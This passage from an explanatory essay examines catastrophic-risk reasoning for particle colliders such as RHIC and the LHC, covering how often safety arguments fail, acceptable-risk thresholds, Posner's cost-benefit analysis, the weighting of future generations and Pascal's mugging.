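or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the calculated figure. Improving the calculation would hardly help. If the physicists got their figure down from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would fall by a tenth of a percent, whereas halving the chance of argument failure would halve it.

The correction matters only when the calculated probability is tiny. If the calculation had given one in a thousand, the corrected figure would also have been one in a thousand. Extra uncertainty may lower a moderate estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. If that calculation is mistaken, nearly any remaining danger will be larger than the estimate.

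The same check applies to a claim that the catastrophe is impossible, because such a claim sets P(X given A) to zero but leaves the other term unchanged. Ord and colleagues also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and that people should take calculated figures at face value, the estimate would be 0.9 × 10^−9 + 0.1 × 10^−6, or about one in ten million. This is still a hundred times the calculated figure.

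### How often arguments fail

Nobody has counted how often safety arguments for dangerous experiments turn out to be wrong, so Ord and colleagues borrowed error rates from other fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. One statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if papers in every journal got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. To estimate how often people make mistakes in simple arithmetic, they looked at hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though a mistake could kill a patient. They assumed risk analysts do better and suggested a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

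Small error rates add up over a long argument. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to get from exploding stars to a bound of 2 in a billion per year on the risk at RHIC. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999^30, or about 0.3 percent, which is far larger than the bound.

These borrowed rates are rough. They come from studies published between 1998 and 2008, mostly in medicine, and physicists may make fewer errors or catch more of them. Many errors are also harmless. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding or copying errors. The factor-of-two slip that Kent corrected in 2015 did not harm his argument, though it stood in the journal version for eleven years, until the legal scholar Eric Johnson queried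 it. The rate in the formula should count only errors that would change the conclusion. It may be lower than one in a thousand for a short argument that many people have checked, and higher for a long new one.

Ord and colleagues suggest splitting the question into three. The theory is the general science, the model applies it to the case at hand, and the calculation gets a number out of the model. The chance that the argument is sound is then

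P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

The product of 99.9, 99 and 99.9 percent is 98.8 percent. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the model, so checking the model further would help most.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of theory failure. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which the planet loses heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay also produces heat inside it. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) gives an example of calculation failure. In August 1999, NASA's Cassini probe, which carried plutonium, swung past the Earth on its way to Saturn. NASA had put the chance that a software error would send it off course at 3 in a trillion. Weeks later, the agency's Mars Climate Orbiter burned up in the Martian atmosphere because some of its software used English units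 instead of metric ones.

That accident involved a different spacecraft, so we can't infer Cassini's true risk from it. But NASA could not have got the figure of 3 in a trillion from experience, because by the 3/n rule that would have taken a trillion flights without such an error.

### Castle Bravo and Challenger

A faulty model caused the worst radiological accident of the American test programme. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, its designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

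According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, 40 percent of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers had assumed would not react. But fast neutrons in the explosion split the lithium-7 too, producing more fuel for fusion. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* records that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese trawler, one of whom died.

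The predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons for Bravo could allow for quantities that the designers knew they had measured poorly, but not for a reaction they had left out. The bomb came from the laboratory whose physicists had shown that the atmosphere would not ignite, so it is worth checking whether that argument could have survived an equally large error. Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the prediction. An error of that size in the energy rates would have eliminated the safety factor of 1.6 that LA-602 gives for the highest temperatures. It would not have affected the report's other margin, since heating enough air would have taken more than 160,000 times as much bomb material as the Trinity device contained.

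People within NASA gave very different estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew. The physicist Richard Feynman compared them in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the breakup of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which killed its crew of seven. Working engineers put the chance at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

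The shuttle programme lost Challenger on its 25th flight. The engineers' estimate implied a 22 percent chance of at least one loss in 25 flights, while the managers' implied 0.025 percent. The accident therefore favoured the engineers' figure by almost 900 to 1. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The managers had no support for their figure even before the accident, because 24 safe flights could show only that the loss rate was probably below about 12 percent. Their own engineers had better information. Bravo and Challenger are famous because the estimates failed, so we cannot use them to judge how often confident estimates fail. But they show that the error can be far larger than the stated uncertainty.

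### Applying the formula to the LHC

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, so Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to accept the experiment based on Giddings and Mangano's argument. As an illustration, they set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of catastrophe would have to be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10^−7.

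They then supposed that only one argument in 10,000 of this apparent quality contains a serious error, which they thought generous. To stay within the limit, P(X given not A) would have to be below 1.5 × 10^−7 / 10^−4, or 0.15 percent. They saw no basis for a value that low without a further argument. They concluded that the safety report should not be the final word, but they did not say that the collider was dangerous.

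The estimate then depends on the 0.15 percent, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what the right value is. The history of RHIC suggests that the right value could be low. The collider had run for about five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case did not account for survivor bias, so the argument had failed in the sense the formula uses. But when they corrected it, they still got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, which supported the original conclusion that the collider was safe.

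### Dragons and dropped pencils

The formula seems to require us to prohibit everything. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed told *The New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability that the LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up". Any argument against the dragons could contain a mistake. If we reuse the figures of one in a thousand for the argument failing and one in a thousand for disaster if it does, the dragons carry a risk of one in a million. By the same calculation, so does dropping a pencil.

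The error is to treat P(X given not A) as the same for every danger. When an argument fails, we return to the prior, the probability we had reason to give the catastrophe without that argument. Nothing in physics or experience suggests that colliders make dragons, so the probability was negligible before anyone argued against it and stays negligible if the argument is bad. If the prior is 10^−20 and the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the formula adds 10^−23 to the risk.

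The black hole scenario had more support than the dragon one, because in 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC could produce black holes under certain assumptions. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* calls the dragon argument a straw man because critics of the LHC were worried about a specific mechanism, and none of them had objected to the tiny chance that quantum mechanics gives to almost anything.

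A prior of 10^−20 can be reasonable even though nobody can test it. Someone could invent a billion ways for a dropped pencil to end the world, no two of which could both happen. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so on average each is at most one in a billion. People have also dropped a great many pencils without ending the world, which lowers the probabilities further. Ord and colleagues make another argument, which works even if the prior is not so small. Without a plausible mechanism, the world is as likely to end because we did not drop the pencil as because we did, so the danger gives us no reason to choose either way.

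Serious cases fall between dragons and well-understood hazards. According to a commentary in APS Physics, no actual theory leads to a black hole that consumes the Earth, and one has to start by assuming that current theories are wrong in several ways. If there were four such assumptions, each with an independent probability of one in ten, the prior would be 1 in 10,000. That is one-fifteenth of the 0.15 percent that Ord and colleagues required, and this reasoning is the sort of further argument they were asking for.

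The estimate of P(X given not A) would still need care, because how an argument fails can be evidence about the danger. If it fails because of an arithmetic error, we learn nothing new about black holes, and the prior doesn't change. If it fails because physicists have misunderstood gravity at short distances, several of the four assumptions become more likely at once, and P(X given not A) could be far above 1 in 10,000.

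### What a second argument adds

A second argument can protect against errors in the first, but only against errors that the two do not share. Suppose two arguments each put the risk at one in a billion, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if both fail. The total risk depends on how many of the failures have a common cause, such as an error in a theory that both arguments use.

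| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both arguments fail | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 percent | 11 in a million | 12 in a billion |
| 10 percent | 101 in a million | 102 in a billion |
| All | 1,000 in a million | 1,001 in a billion |

The second argument cuts the risk by a factor of about 500 if the errors are fully independent, but only by a factor of ten if a tenth of the failures have a common cause. In that case, a third argument with the same weakness would barely reduce the risk further.

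Some physicists wanted to go further and multiply the risk figures themselves. In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001), the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero describes an eminent colleague who proposed multiplying the limits from theory by the limit from cosmic rays. Calogero replied with the example of a box containing one black ball and one white ball. The chance of drawing the black ball is one half in theory, and also one half according to a record of past draws. Nobody would multiply the two and conclude that the chance is a quarter. The two arguments support the same answer, which makes that answer less likely to be wrong.

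The safety arguments for RHIC shared assumptions. Kent notes that an error in the theory of strangelets could undermine both the theoretical case for safety and the cosmic-ray bounds. Giddings and Mangano did better with black holes by arranging their arguments in layers. The argument from electric charge was needed only if the holes failed to evaporate, and the argument from white dwarfs only if the holes also lost their charge. But the same two people wrote all three arguments, so something they overlooked could affect all of them.

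Reviewers can all miss the same flaw too. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnets burst during a test because its designers at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Reviewers had also missed the flaw in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002. If each review had an independent 90 percent chance of finding it, all four would fail only once in 10,000 times. More likely by far, the reviewers were all looking at the same things.

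Other people who redo a calculation can catch arithmetic errors, but they will repeat any fault in the model. An argument based on different physics and different data can avoid that fault.

### The second version of the RHIC report

The RHIC safety case changed after officials had relied on it. In July 1999, about two months before its review committee finished, Brookhaven announced that there was "no chance" of a disaster (Physics World, *Newspaper heightens collider fears*, 1999). In the first version of the committee's report, published in October, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that two of their weaker lunar bounds still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent calculated that, over ten years of operation, those bounds allowed a risk of about 1 in 10,000 in one case and 1 in 50,000 in the other.

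Jaffe and colleagues also wrote in the first version that the supernova bound was 100 million times lower than the value needed for RHIC to be safe. That value was the rate at which RHIC would produce an average of one dangerous strangelet in ten years, which means a 1 − e^−1, or 63 percent, chance of producing at least one. The bound was therefore compared with a rate that would probably destroy the Earth, when readers needed a comparison with an acceptable risk. Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound of 2 in a billion per year allows a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over that period.

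After Kent objected, Jaffe and colleagues issued a revised version in May 2000. They tightened the lunar bounds tenfold, removed the reassuring descriptions and said they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. They now based their case on theory, which they considered sufficient by itself. Kent thought this an adequate scientific response, but he understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to get new authorisation or to tell the press. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original. According to Johnson, the laboratory later upgraded the collider and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

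### Who does the checking

CERN set up a safety group for the LHC in 2007, and all five members, including Mangano, came from its own theory division. Mangano's co-author Giddings did not work for CERN but expected to take up a visiting position there. John Ellis, another CERN theorist who worked on the safety report, later said that such reviews had no scientific motivation and called them "a foregone conclusion", because he thought the cosmic-ray argument answered every new speculation. He may have been right, but someone who is sure of the answer is less likely to find a mistake in the argument for it.

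Calogero, like Kent, wanted assessors with no stake in the experiment. He proposed two teams. A blue team would try to assess the danger objectively, while a red team would use sound science to try to prove that the experiment was dangerous. They would then compare their findings and criticise each other's work. He thought everyone who had studied the risk at RHIC so far had worked as a blue team and had paid too much attention to public relations. He wanted the work done early, before a laboratory had spent so much that cancelling would be painful. He said he would be puzzled if assessing the risk cost less than a few percent of the experiment's budget.

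The people who understand an experiment best usually want it to go ahead. CERN has said that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. An assessor with a stake can still be useful. Dar and colleagues had links to CERN, which was planning a similar heavy-ion experiment and could have suffered from a delay at RHIC. They exposed the weakness in Brookhaven's lunar argument, and Brookhaven's physicists then described a gap in Dar's. Both groups still concluded that RHIC was safe. Kent, who had some CERN funding, asked whether the bounds were low enough to justify that conclusion.

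Neither group had a threshold to compare its bounds with, so each could decide for itself what counted as comfortable. If Brookhaven had agreed on a limit beforehand, as Kent recommends, and set it at, say, one in a billion, somebody would have noticed that the 1 in 10,000 its committee called comfortable was far above the limit.

Judges and officials usually cannot check the physics themselves. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* recommends that courts look at the assessors' careers and loyalties, and at how complicated their argument is. Bias will not make anyone believe that two and two are five, but a long chain of reasoning involves many choices of data and assumptions, and bias can affect each of them. Someone without technical training can put these questions to any risk report:

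1. Is the main figure an estimate or a bound, and what period does it cover?
2. Which assumption is most likely to be wrong, and what happens to the figure if it is?
3. If the whole argument fails, is there still a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen?
4. Which theories, data and people do the supporting arguments have in common?
5. Does the model also predict smaller accidents, and do those predictions match the record?
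6. Who has repeated the calculation, and who has tried to prove that the experiment is dangerous?
7. What would the assessors lose if the experiment stopped?
8. Who set the acceptable level of risk, and had they already seen the result?
9. Has the argument changed since officials approved the experiment, and have they approved the new version?

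## How low the risk must be: weighing expected losses against benefits

Deciding whether to run an experiment takes both a well-checked probability of catastrophe and a limit on how high that probability may be. American agencies have used very different limits. Johnson notes that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act when a substance gives one person a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The Department of Energy let RHIC start even though, under one model in its safety report, the risk of killing everybody could be as high as one in 10,000. With seven billion people alive, that would be 700,000 expected deaths.

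### The break-even rule

Suppose an experiment brings a benefit B if it goes well and a loss L if it causes a catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − p) × B − p × L.

This is positive when

p < B / (B + L).

If L is far larger than B, adding B to the bottom of the fraction makes almost no difference, and the rule becomes

p < B / L.

The stopping threshold is roughly the benefit divided by the loss. With 8 billion lives at stake and a benefit worth 1,000 lives, the threshold is 1,000 / (8 × 10^9), or 1.25 in 10 million. At that probability, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, equal to the benefit.

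A catastrophe might also prevent all future generations from existing. If that loss is 10^17 lives, the threshold drops to 1,000 / 10^17, or one in 100 trillion, which is 12.5 million times lower. An experiment with a one-in-a-billion risk would be well below the first threshold but 100,000 times above the second.

We need the full version of the rule when the benefit is comparable to the loss. If an experiment would save as many lives as it puts at risk, the threshold is 50 percent. This is why Nick Bostrom's calculation for AI can justify risks that no collider physicist would defend.

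B is only the benefit the experiment adds over the best alternative, which may be to run it later. *Extinction Risks and Particle Physics* appeared on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, shortly before the LHC was due to start. One reader replied that physicists could spend the next ten to fifty years studying the danger and still get almost all the benefits. If so, starting at once added only the value of having the results sooner.

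### Kent's argument for a far lower limit

Kent instead looked for the threshold by asking what losses people already refuse to accept. He began with the bound that Dar and colleagues had derived from supernovas, a risk of at most 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years. For a world population of six billion, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest of the lunar bounds allows up to 60,000.

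He argued that an experiment certain to kill one person does not pose a negligible risk. To call RHIC's risk negligible, physicists would therefore have to show that the expected number of deaths was well below one, which requires the probability of catastrophe to be well below 1.6 in 10 billion. The supernova bound is too high, and so are two of the three lunar bounds. The third lunar bound allows an expected toll of about one-eighth of a death, which is negligible only if a one-in-eight chance of killing one person is negligible.

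A probability of 2 in 100 million sounds reassuring because people are used to judging risks to themselves. Kent compares it to an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. The Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* says it is within a factor of ten of the risk that regulators aim for after cleaning up a toxic waste site. Unlike a waste site, which endangers its neighbours, a strangelet would endanger everyone.

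Kent then used two principles from risk analysis to show that expected deaths are a fair measure of how bad a gamble is. The first is risk aversion, which means treating a gamble as at least as bad as its average outcome. This is why people buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit. The second is that each death counts for no less as the number of deaths rises. Six billion deaths are 50 million times as many as 120, so they are at least 50 million times as bad. A one-in-50-million chance of six billion deaths is therefore at least as bad on average as 120 deaths, and risk aversion makes the gamble at least as bad as its average. So RHIC at the supernova bound would be at least as bad as an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

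Kent was sure that no government would have authorised such an experiment. He guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten certain deaths. If the limit is ten deaths in a world population of 6 billion, the risk threshold is 10 / (6 × 10^9), or 1.7 in a billion over the life of the experiment, a twelfth of the supernova bound.

A critic can reject either principle. A government might prefer the gamble to 120 certain deaths because the gamble will almost certainly kill nobody. Each death might also be a smaller loss if everyone died. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about whether courts could stop the LHC, observes that part of the harm of a death is other people's grief, and extinction would leave nobody to grieve. A critic can also dispute the guess of ten deaths. Governments approve roads and dams knowing that some people will probably die, so the acceptable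 number depends on how much the project is worth.

Kent then compared RHIC with British rules for disposing of solid nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required the annual risk of serious harm to health to be below 1 in 100,000, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it was below one in a million. These figures applied to the people most at risk, usually between a few and a few hundred, and a typical accident would kill fewer than ten. Kent took the rules to forbid a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. That is 5 × 10^−6 expected deaths a year. To keep expected deaths that low when six billion lives are at stake, the probability must be below

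5 × 10^−6 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^−16,

or about 10^−15 a year. An experiment at this limit would kill an average of one person every 170,000 years. The supernova bound, at 2 in a billion a year, is two million times higher.

This is the easiest step to reject, because the Board's figures limited the risk to each exposed person, and Kent turned them into a limit on expected deaths. At the supernova bound, each person's annual risk from RHIC is 500 times lower than one in a million, so the experiment would meet the British standard if the standard limits only individual risk. But under that reading, the standard would also allow a one-in-a-million chance every year of killing everybody, which is 6,000 expected deaths annually. The Board wrote its rules for small groups, so we can't infer from them which reading it would have chosen for the whole planet.

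The last step adds future lives. Kent supposed that about 10^10 people would be alive at any time for the billion years the Earth has left, each living about 100 years. The number of lives is then

10^10 × 10^9 / 10^2 = 10^17,

or ten million times the number alive at once. Dividing the previous limit by ten million gives 10^−22 a year. Kent called this a crude calculation, and it leaves out any settlement of other planets, which could make the number far larger.

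Someone could doubt that humanity will last that long, or deny that preventing a life is a loss comparable to ending one. In support of counting future people equally, Kent cites the Board's guidance that they should get at least as much protection as people alive now. That guidance covers people who will exist and might come into contact with the waste, but doesn't address whether they ought to exist. Kent admits that it is hard to say who bears the loss if future people never exist.

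Kent suggested asking, as a test, whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, if the planet remained fit for life. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must place a high value on the generations that could follow. He did not know which answer most people would give.

Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, derived similarly low limits, all at or below 10^−20, from duties to future people, including treating them fairly and keeping their options open.

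### Is it absurd to multiply by the world's population?

Álvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the supernova bound and led CERN's panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent thought this remark should make people hesitate before trusting physicists to analyse risk.

De Rújula would be right to object if anyone had presented 120 as a forecast, because physicists had theoretical reasons to think the true number was zero. Hemel's *The End of the World As We Know It?* recounts that Harvard physicists made this point to a student reporter. One of them, Gary Feldman, said comparing risks with benefits is useful only if the risk is not zero. But this defence relies on theory, whereas Kent was attacking the claim that the bound was reassuring by itself. The defence must also allow for the chance that the theory is wrong, and multiplying that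 chance by the population is no more absurd than the original multiplication.

Beckstead, Singer and Wage use a smaller disaster to defend multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the loss it would cause. They argue that nobody would ignore a one-in-1,000 chance of a meltdown at a nuclear reactor just because the probability was small. This is convincing for one in 1,000, but it doesn't show that multiplication is still a good guide at 10^−22. Some philosophers doubt that expected value should guide decisions at probabilities that small.

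### The missing benefits

A limit of 10^−15 a year does not depend on the experiment's benefits, but regulators often consider benefits. According to Johnson, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tolerated a 1.3-in-10,000 increase in the chance of cancer from plant accidents because of the benefits of nuclear power.

Kent accepted that this criticism affects the limit he took from the radiation rules. RHIC might lead to a discovery that saved a great many lives, and the chance of that could be small but still much larger than 10^−15. Research can also do unforeseen harm, so this argument requires science to do more good than harm on balance. He thought the criticism did not affect his comparison with 120 certain deaths, because people who would reject an experiment certain to kill 120 people already know that RHIC will advance physics. The physicists had claimed that the risk was negligible,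 and Kent added that benefits can justify a risk but cannot make it negligible.

If the benefits also reach future generations, the size of the future may not matter at all. The Practical Ethics post gives an argument that it credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Suppose N people will ever live, and the experiment either ends humanity, with probability p, or makes every life X times as good. Without the experiment the total value is N, and with it the expected value is (1 − p) × N × X. The experiment is worth running if

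X > 1 / (1 − p).

N cancels out, so the answer is the same for 8 billion people as for 10^17. When p is one in a billion, an average improvement of just over one part in a billion is enough. The post suggests that particle physics has already exceeded that, partly because a researcher at CERN invented the World Wide Web.

One reader replied that benefits may fade over time, like ripples spreading in a pond. Suppose an experiment makes life 1 percent better for 1,000 years, in a future that would otherwise last a billion years with a constant population. It improves a millionth of the future by 1 percent, so the threshold is 1 in 100 million. If the improvement lasted for the whole billion years, the threshold would be about 1 percent, a million times higher.

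The post's defender answered that fundamental knowledge might not fade, citing Pythagoras' theorem. But somebody else would surely have found the theorem if Pythagoras had never lived. Most facts about particles would probably also be found without any particular experiment, so an experiment's lasting contribution may be only that people learn them earlier.

### Would such limits stop everything?

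Some people who discussed Kent's limits with him called them Utopian and warned that they would end collider research and much else. Kent thought this was defeatist. Regulators already demand risks below one in a million, and he thought researchers could get much lower bounds on particular dangers if they made the effort. For example, more theoretical work before RHIC started could have considerably tightened the bounds on its risks. He was willing to reconsider if somebody identified specific activities that his limits would make impossible.

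The more serious difficulty is proving that an experiment meets such a limit. Suppose a safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. By the formula of Ord and colleagues, it can establish a risk below 10^−22 only if the chance of catastrophe when the argument fails is below 10^−19. Physicists could defend a number that low for a catastrophe caused by dragons, but hardly for one caused by strangelets. The bounds that Jaffe and colleagues gave for RHIC are below 10^−22 a year only for vacuum decay, even with no allowance for mistakes. In practice, an experiment could meet this limit only if nobody had proposed a credible way for it to cause a catastrophe.

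### The asteroid test

Some of the people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a much looser standard. A 10-kilometre-wide asteroid hits the Earth about once every 100 million years and might kill everyone. Kent allowed up to a factor of ten for the chance that some people would survive, which gives a natural extinction risk of between 10^−8 and 10^−9 a year. Under this "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 10^−9 a year, or far below that in a stricter version.

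The test is appealing because a risk that small barely changes humanity's prospects. Kent found that many thoughtful people accepted it, but he did not see why one danger should excuse another that we could easily avoid. Nobody would let an industry kill 10,000 unwilling people a year on the grounds that everyone alive today will almost certainly die within 120 years anyway. The asteroid risk is also partly avoidable, since astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids and engineers may be able to deflect them. Applying the test to each experiment separately also fails to limit the total risk, because ten experiments that each just pass would together be as dangerous as the asteroids.

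The table applies each limit to RHIC, assuming that it runs for ten years with six billion people alive.

| Standard | Highest acceptable risk per year | Supernova bound compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid test | 10^−9 | 2 times too high |
| Ten expected deaths in ten years | 1.7 × 10^−10 | 12 times too high |
| One expected death in ten years | 1.7 × 10^−11 | 120 times too high |
| British radiation rules | 10^−15 | 2 million times too high |
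| The same rules, counting future lives | 10^−22 | 20 trillion times too high |

RHIC narrowly fails even the asteroid test if its risk is judged by the supernova bound. The margin is so small that the result depends on how often large asteroids strike, which Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, puts at once every 50 to 100 million years.

Natural dangers do belong in the calculation, because they reduce the expected loss from a catastrophe. If asteroids have a 10^−8 chance of causing extinction each year, humanity can expect to last about 100 million years instead of a billion. The number of future lives at stake falls tenfold, so the last limit in the table rises from 10^−22 to 10^−21, which is still a trillion times stricter than the asteroid test.

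The right limit for one danger also depends partly on what society does about the others. The American Economic Association describes research in which an asteroid defence becomes less valuable once climate change is no longer a threat, because people in a safer world are less willing to pay to remove the next risk.

### Posner's price on extinction

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, attempted a full cost-benefit analysis of RHIC in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). According to Parson's review of the book, Posner supposed that RHIC would cost $1.7 billion and produce benefits of $250 million a year for ten years. Discounted at 3 percent a year, the benefits come to about $2.1 billion, which leaves a gain of roughly $400 million if nothing goes wrong.

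Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, valuing six billion lives at $50,000 each and doubling the total to allow for future generations. He assumed an annual probability of one in 10 million, which gives an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years after discounting. Subtracting that from RHIC's estimated gain of $400 million leaves a loss of $100 million, so on these figures Brookhaven should not have built the collider.

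Parson shows how easily the answer changes. If the benefits were $200 million a year, RHIC would barely cover its costs even with no risk, and Posner suspected that the true benefits were close to zero. Posner also treated an upper bound on the risk as an estimate, since his figure of one in 10 million lies between two teams' upper bounds. Using the supernova bound instead reduces the expected loss to $10 million, which makes RHIC worth building, and using the lowest lunar bound reduces it to about $10,000.

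The figure of $50,000 a life attracted the most criticism. Economists estimate the value of a life from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. Hemel cites a median of about $7 million for American workers. Posner argued that people care disproportionately less about very small risks and may demand nothing for bearing the smallest. He therefore reduced the usual value about a hundredfold for probabilities below one in a million. The philosopher Peter Singer called this argument "bizarre", though Hemel found it rather intuitive.

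Parson points out that the amount people will pay to avoid a risk already falls in proportion to the risk, so there is no need to cut the value of a life as well. At $5 million a life, avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth half a cent. Someone who asks for no compensation may not care about half a cent, but if six billion people each face that risk, the total is $30 million. *The Black Hole Case* makes the related objection that a person killed by an unlikely accident is just as dead as one killed by a likely accident.

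*The Black Hole Case* also calculates other monetary values for extinction. The table shows the highest annual risk of extinction that would be acceptable at each value if RHIC's gain, before counting that risk, is $400 million.

| Price on extinction | What it counts | Highest acceptable risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| $600 trillion | Six billion lives at $50,000, doubled | 8 × 10^−8 |
| $30 quadrillion | Six billion lives at $5 million | 1.6 × 10^−9 |
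| $3.87 × 10^24 | Five billion years of human life, at $129,000 per person per year | 1.2 × 10^−17 |
| Nothing | No damages for death itself | No limit |

The last row comes from American law, which generally awards damages for a victim's suffering and a family's loss but not for the death itself. Under that rule, a quick end to the world would leave no one to compensate, and few people would want to decide the matter that way. Even without that row, the limits differ by a factor of more than six billion. The supernova bound of 2 × 10^−9 a year is acceptable at Posner's price but slightly too high at the more conventional one.

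*The Black Hole Case* concludes that cost-benefit analysis does little to help answer the question. *Catastrophe* also drew a reply, *Are accelerators dangerous?*, in a physics magazine. The reply attributes Posner's position to a fear of large calamities and notes that he admitted the benefits, cost and probability were all hard to estimate. Parson thought cost-benefit analysis was useful because it made people ask what a collider is worth to society. But he expected the decision to depend on whether people valued restraint or the pursuit of knowledge more, and any calculation would probably come afterwards, to justify it.

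### Whose lives count, who agreed and who gains

The threshold can remain very low even if we value future people less than present ones. If each future life counts for only 1 percent of a present one, the 10^17 future lives count as 10^15, and the threshold for the experiment with a benefit worth 1,000 lives is one in a trillion. That is still 125,000 times lower than if only people alive today mattered.

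Discounting by a fixed percentage each year has a much larger effect. At 1 percent a year, a billion years of human life are worth as much as 100 undiscounted years, or about one lifetime. The loss returns to around 8 billion lives, and the threshold to about one in 10 million. But this method also counts a death 500 years from now as less than a hundredth of a death today. Kent rejected such preferences because he saw no good reason to favour a stranger alive today over a stranger in the future.

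Consent matters too. The wage figures behind Posner's calculation come from workers who accepted danger in return for pay, but most of the people RHIC might have endangered had never heard of it and got nothing in exchange. Many people think imposing a death on someone is worse than failing to save a life. If an imposed death counts ten times as much as a life saved, the threshold falls from 1.25 in 10 million to 1.25 in 100 million.

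Nobody can ask 8 billion people for permission, let alone people not yet born, so someone has to decide for them how much weight to give each possible loss and benefit. *Democratising Risk* asks how researchers can keep their own assumptions out of analyses that affect people with different values. Kent wanted the risk limit to follow majority opinion, and warned that most people might not share his view of future lives.

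The break-even rule also ignores who receives the benefit. Posner thought RHIC mainly satisfied physicists' curiosity. Johnson quotes Posner's view that, without a good account of how the collider helps everyone else, even a slight risk of global catastrophe is a "compelling argument" against funding it.

A government whose country receives the benefit can easily set the limit too high. Suppose an experiment would save 1,000 lives, all in a country with 4 percent of the world's population, and that country's government counts only its own citizens. It weighs the 1,000 lives against a loss of 320 million, so it accepts a probability of catastrophe of up to about 3 in a million, 25 times the limit it would set if it counted everyone. At that probability, people in the rest of the world face about 24,000 expected deaths and gain nothing.

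## When tiny probabilities take over the calculation

Under the break-even rule, an experiment should stop when the probability of catastrophe exceeds the benefit divided by the loss. Any probability above zero, however small, therefore justifies stopping if the loss is large enough. Once future generations count, there is no consensus on how large the loss could be, so a decision about a collider can depend less on evidence about the collider than on how large a future the decision-maker assumes. Mathematicians noticed this kind of problem in gambling in the early eighteenth century, and philosophers still disagree about what to do instead.

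### Pascal's mugging

The best-known case comes from Bostrom's *Pascal’s mugging* (2009), a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway. It contains 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers to repay him in extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10^−16) that the man has such powers and would use them to keep any promise he made. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days. The expected gain is

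10^−16 × 10^18 = 100 days,

at a cost of one day. Pascal maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

The mugger has given almost no evidence. He wins because he names the reward after hearing the probability and can make it as large as he needs. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal defends himself well against this by giving the mugger a one-in-1,000 chance of repaying 100 livres but a much lower chance of repaying 20,000, which the mugger probably doesn't have. If the probability falls faster than the reward rises, a bigger promise is worth less. The mugger gets around this by asking how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant, and Pascal mistakenly answers with a single number.

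Bostrom's mugger promises a gain. In the original version by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, described in EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, which is closer to the argument for stopping an experiment. Suppose the chance that a collider makes man-eating dragons is 10^−20. With 10^17 future lives at stake, the expected loss is a thousandth of a life. But if humanity might settle other planets and the number of future lives is 10^30, the expected loss is 10 billion lives, even though the chance of dragons hasn't changed.

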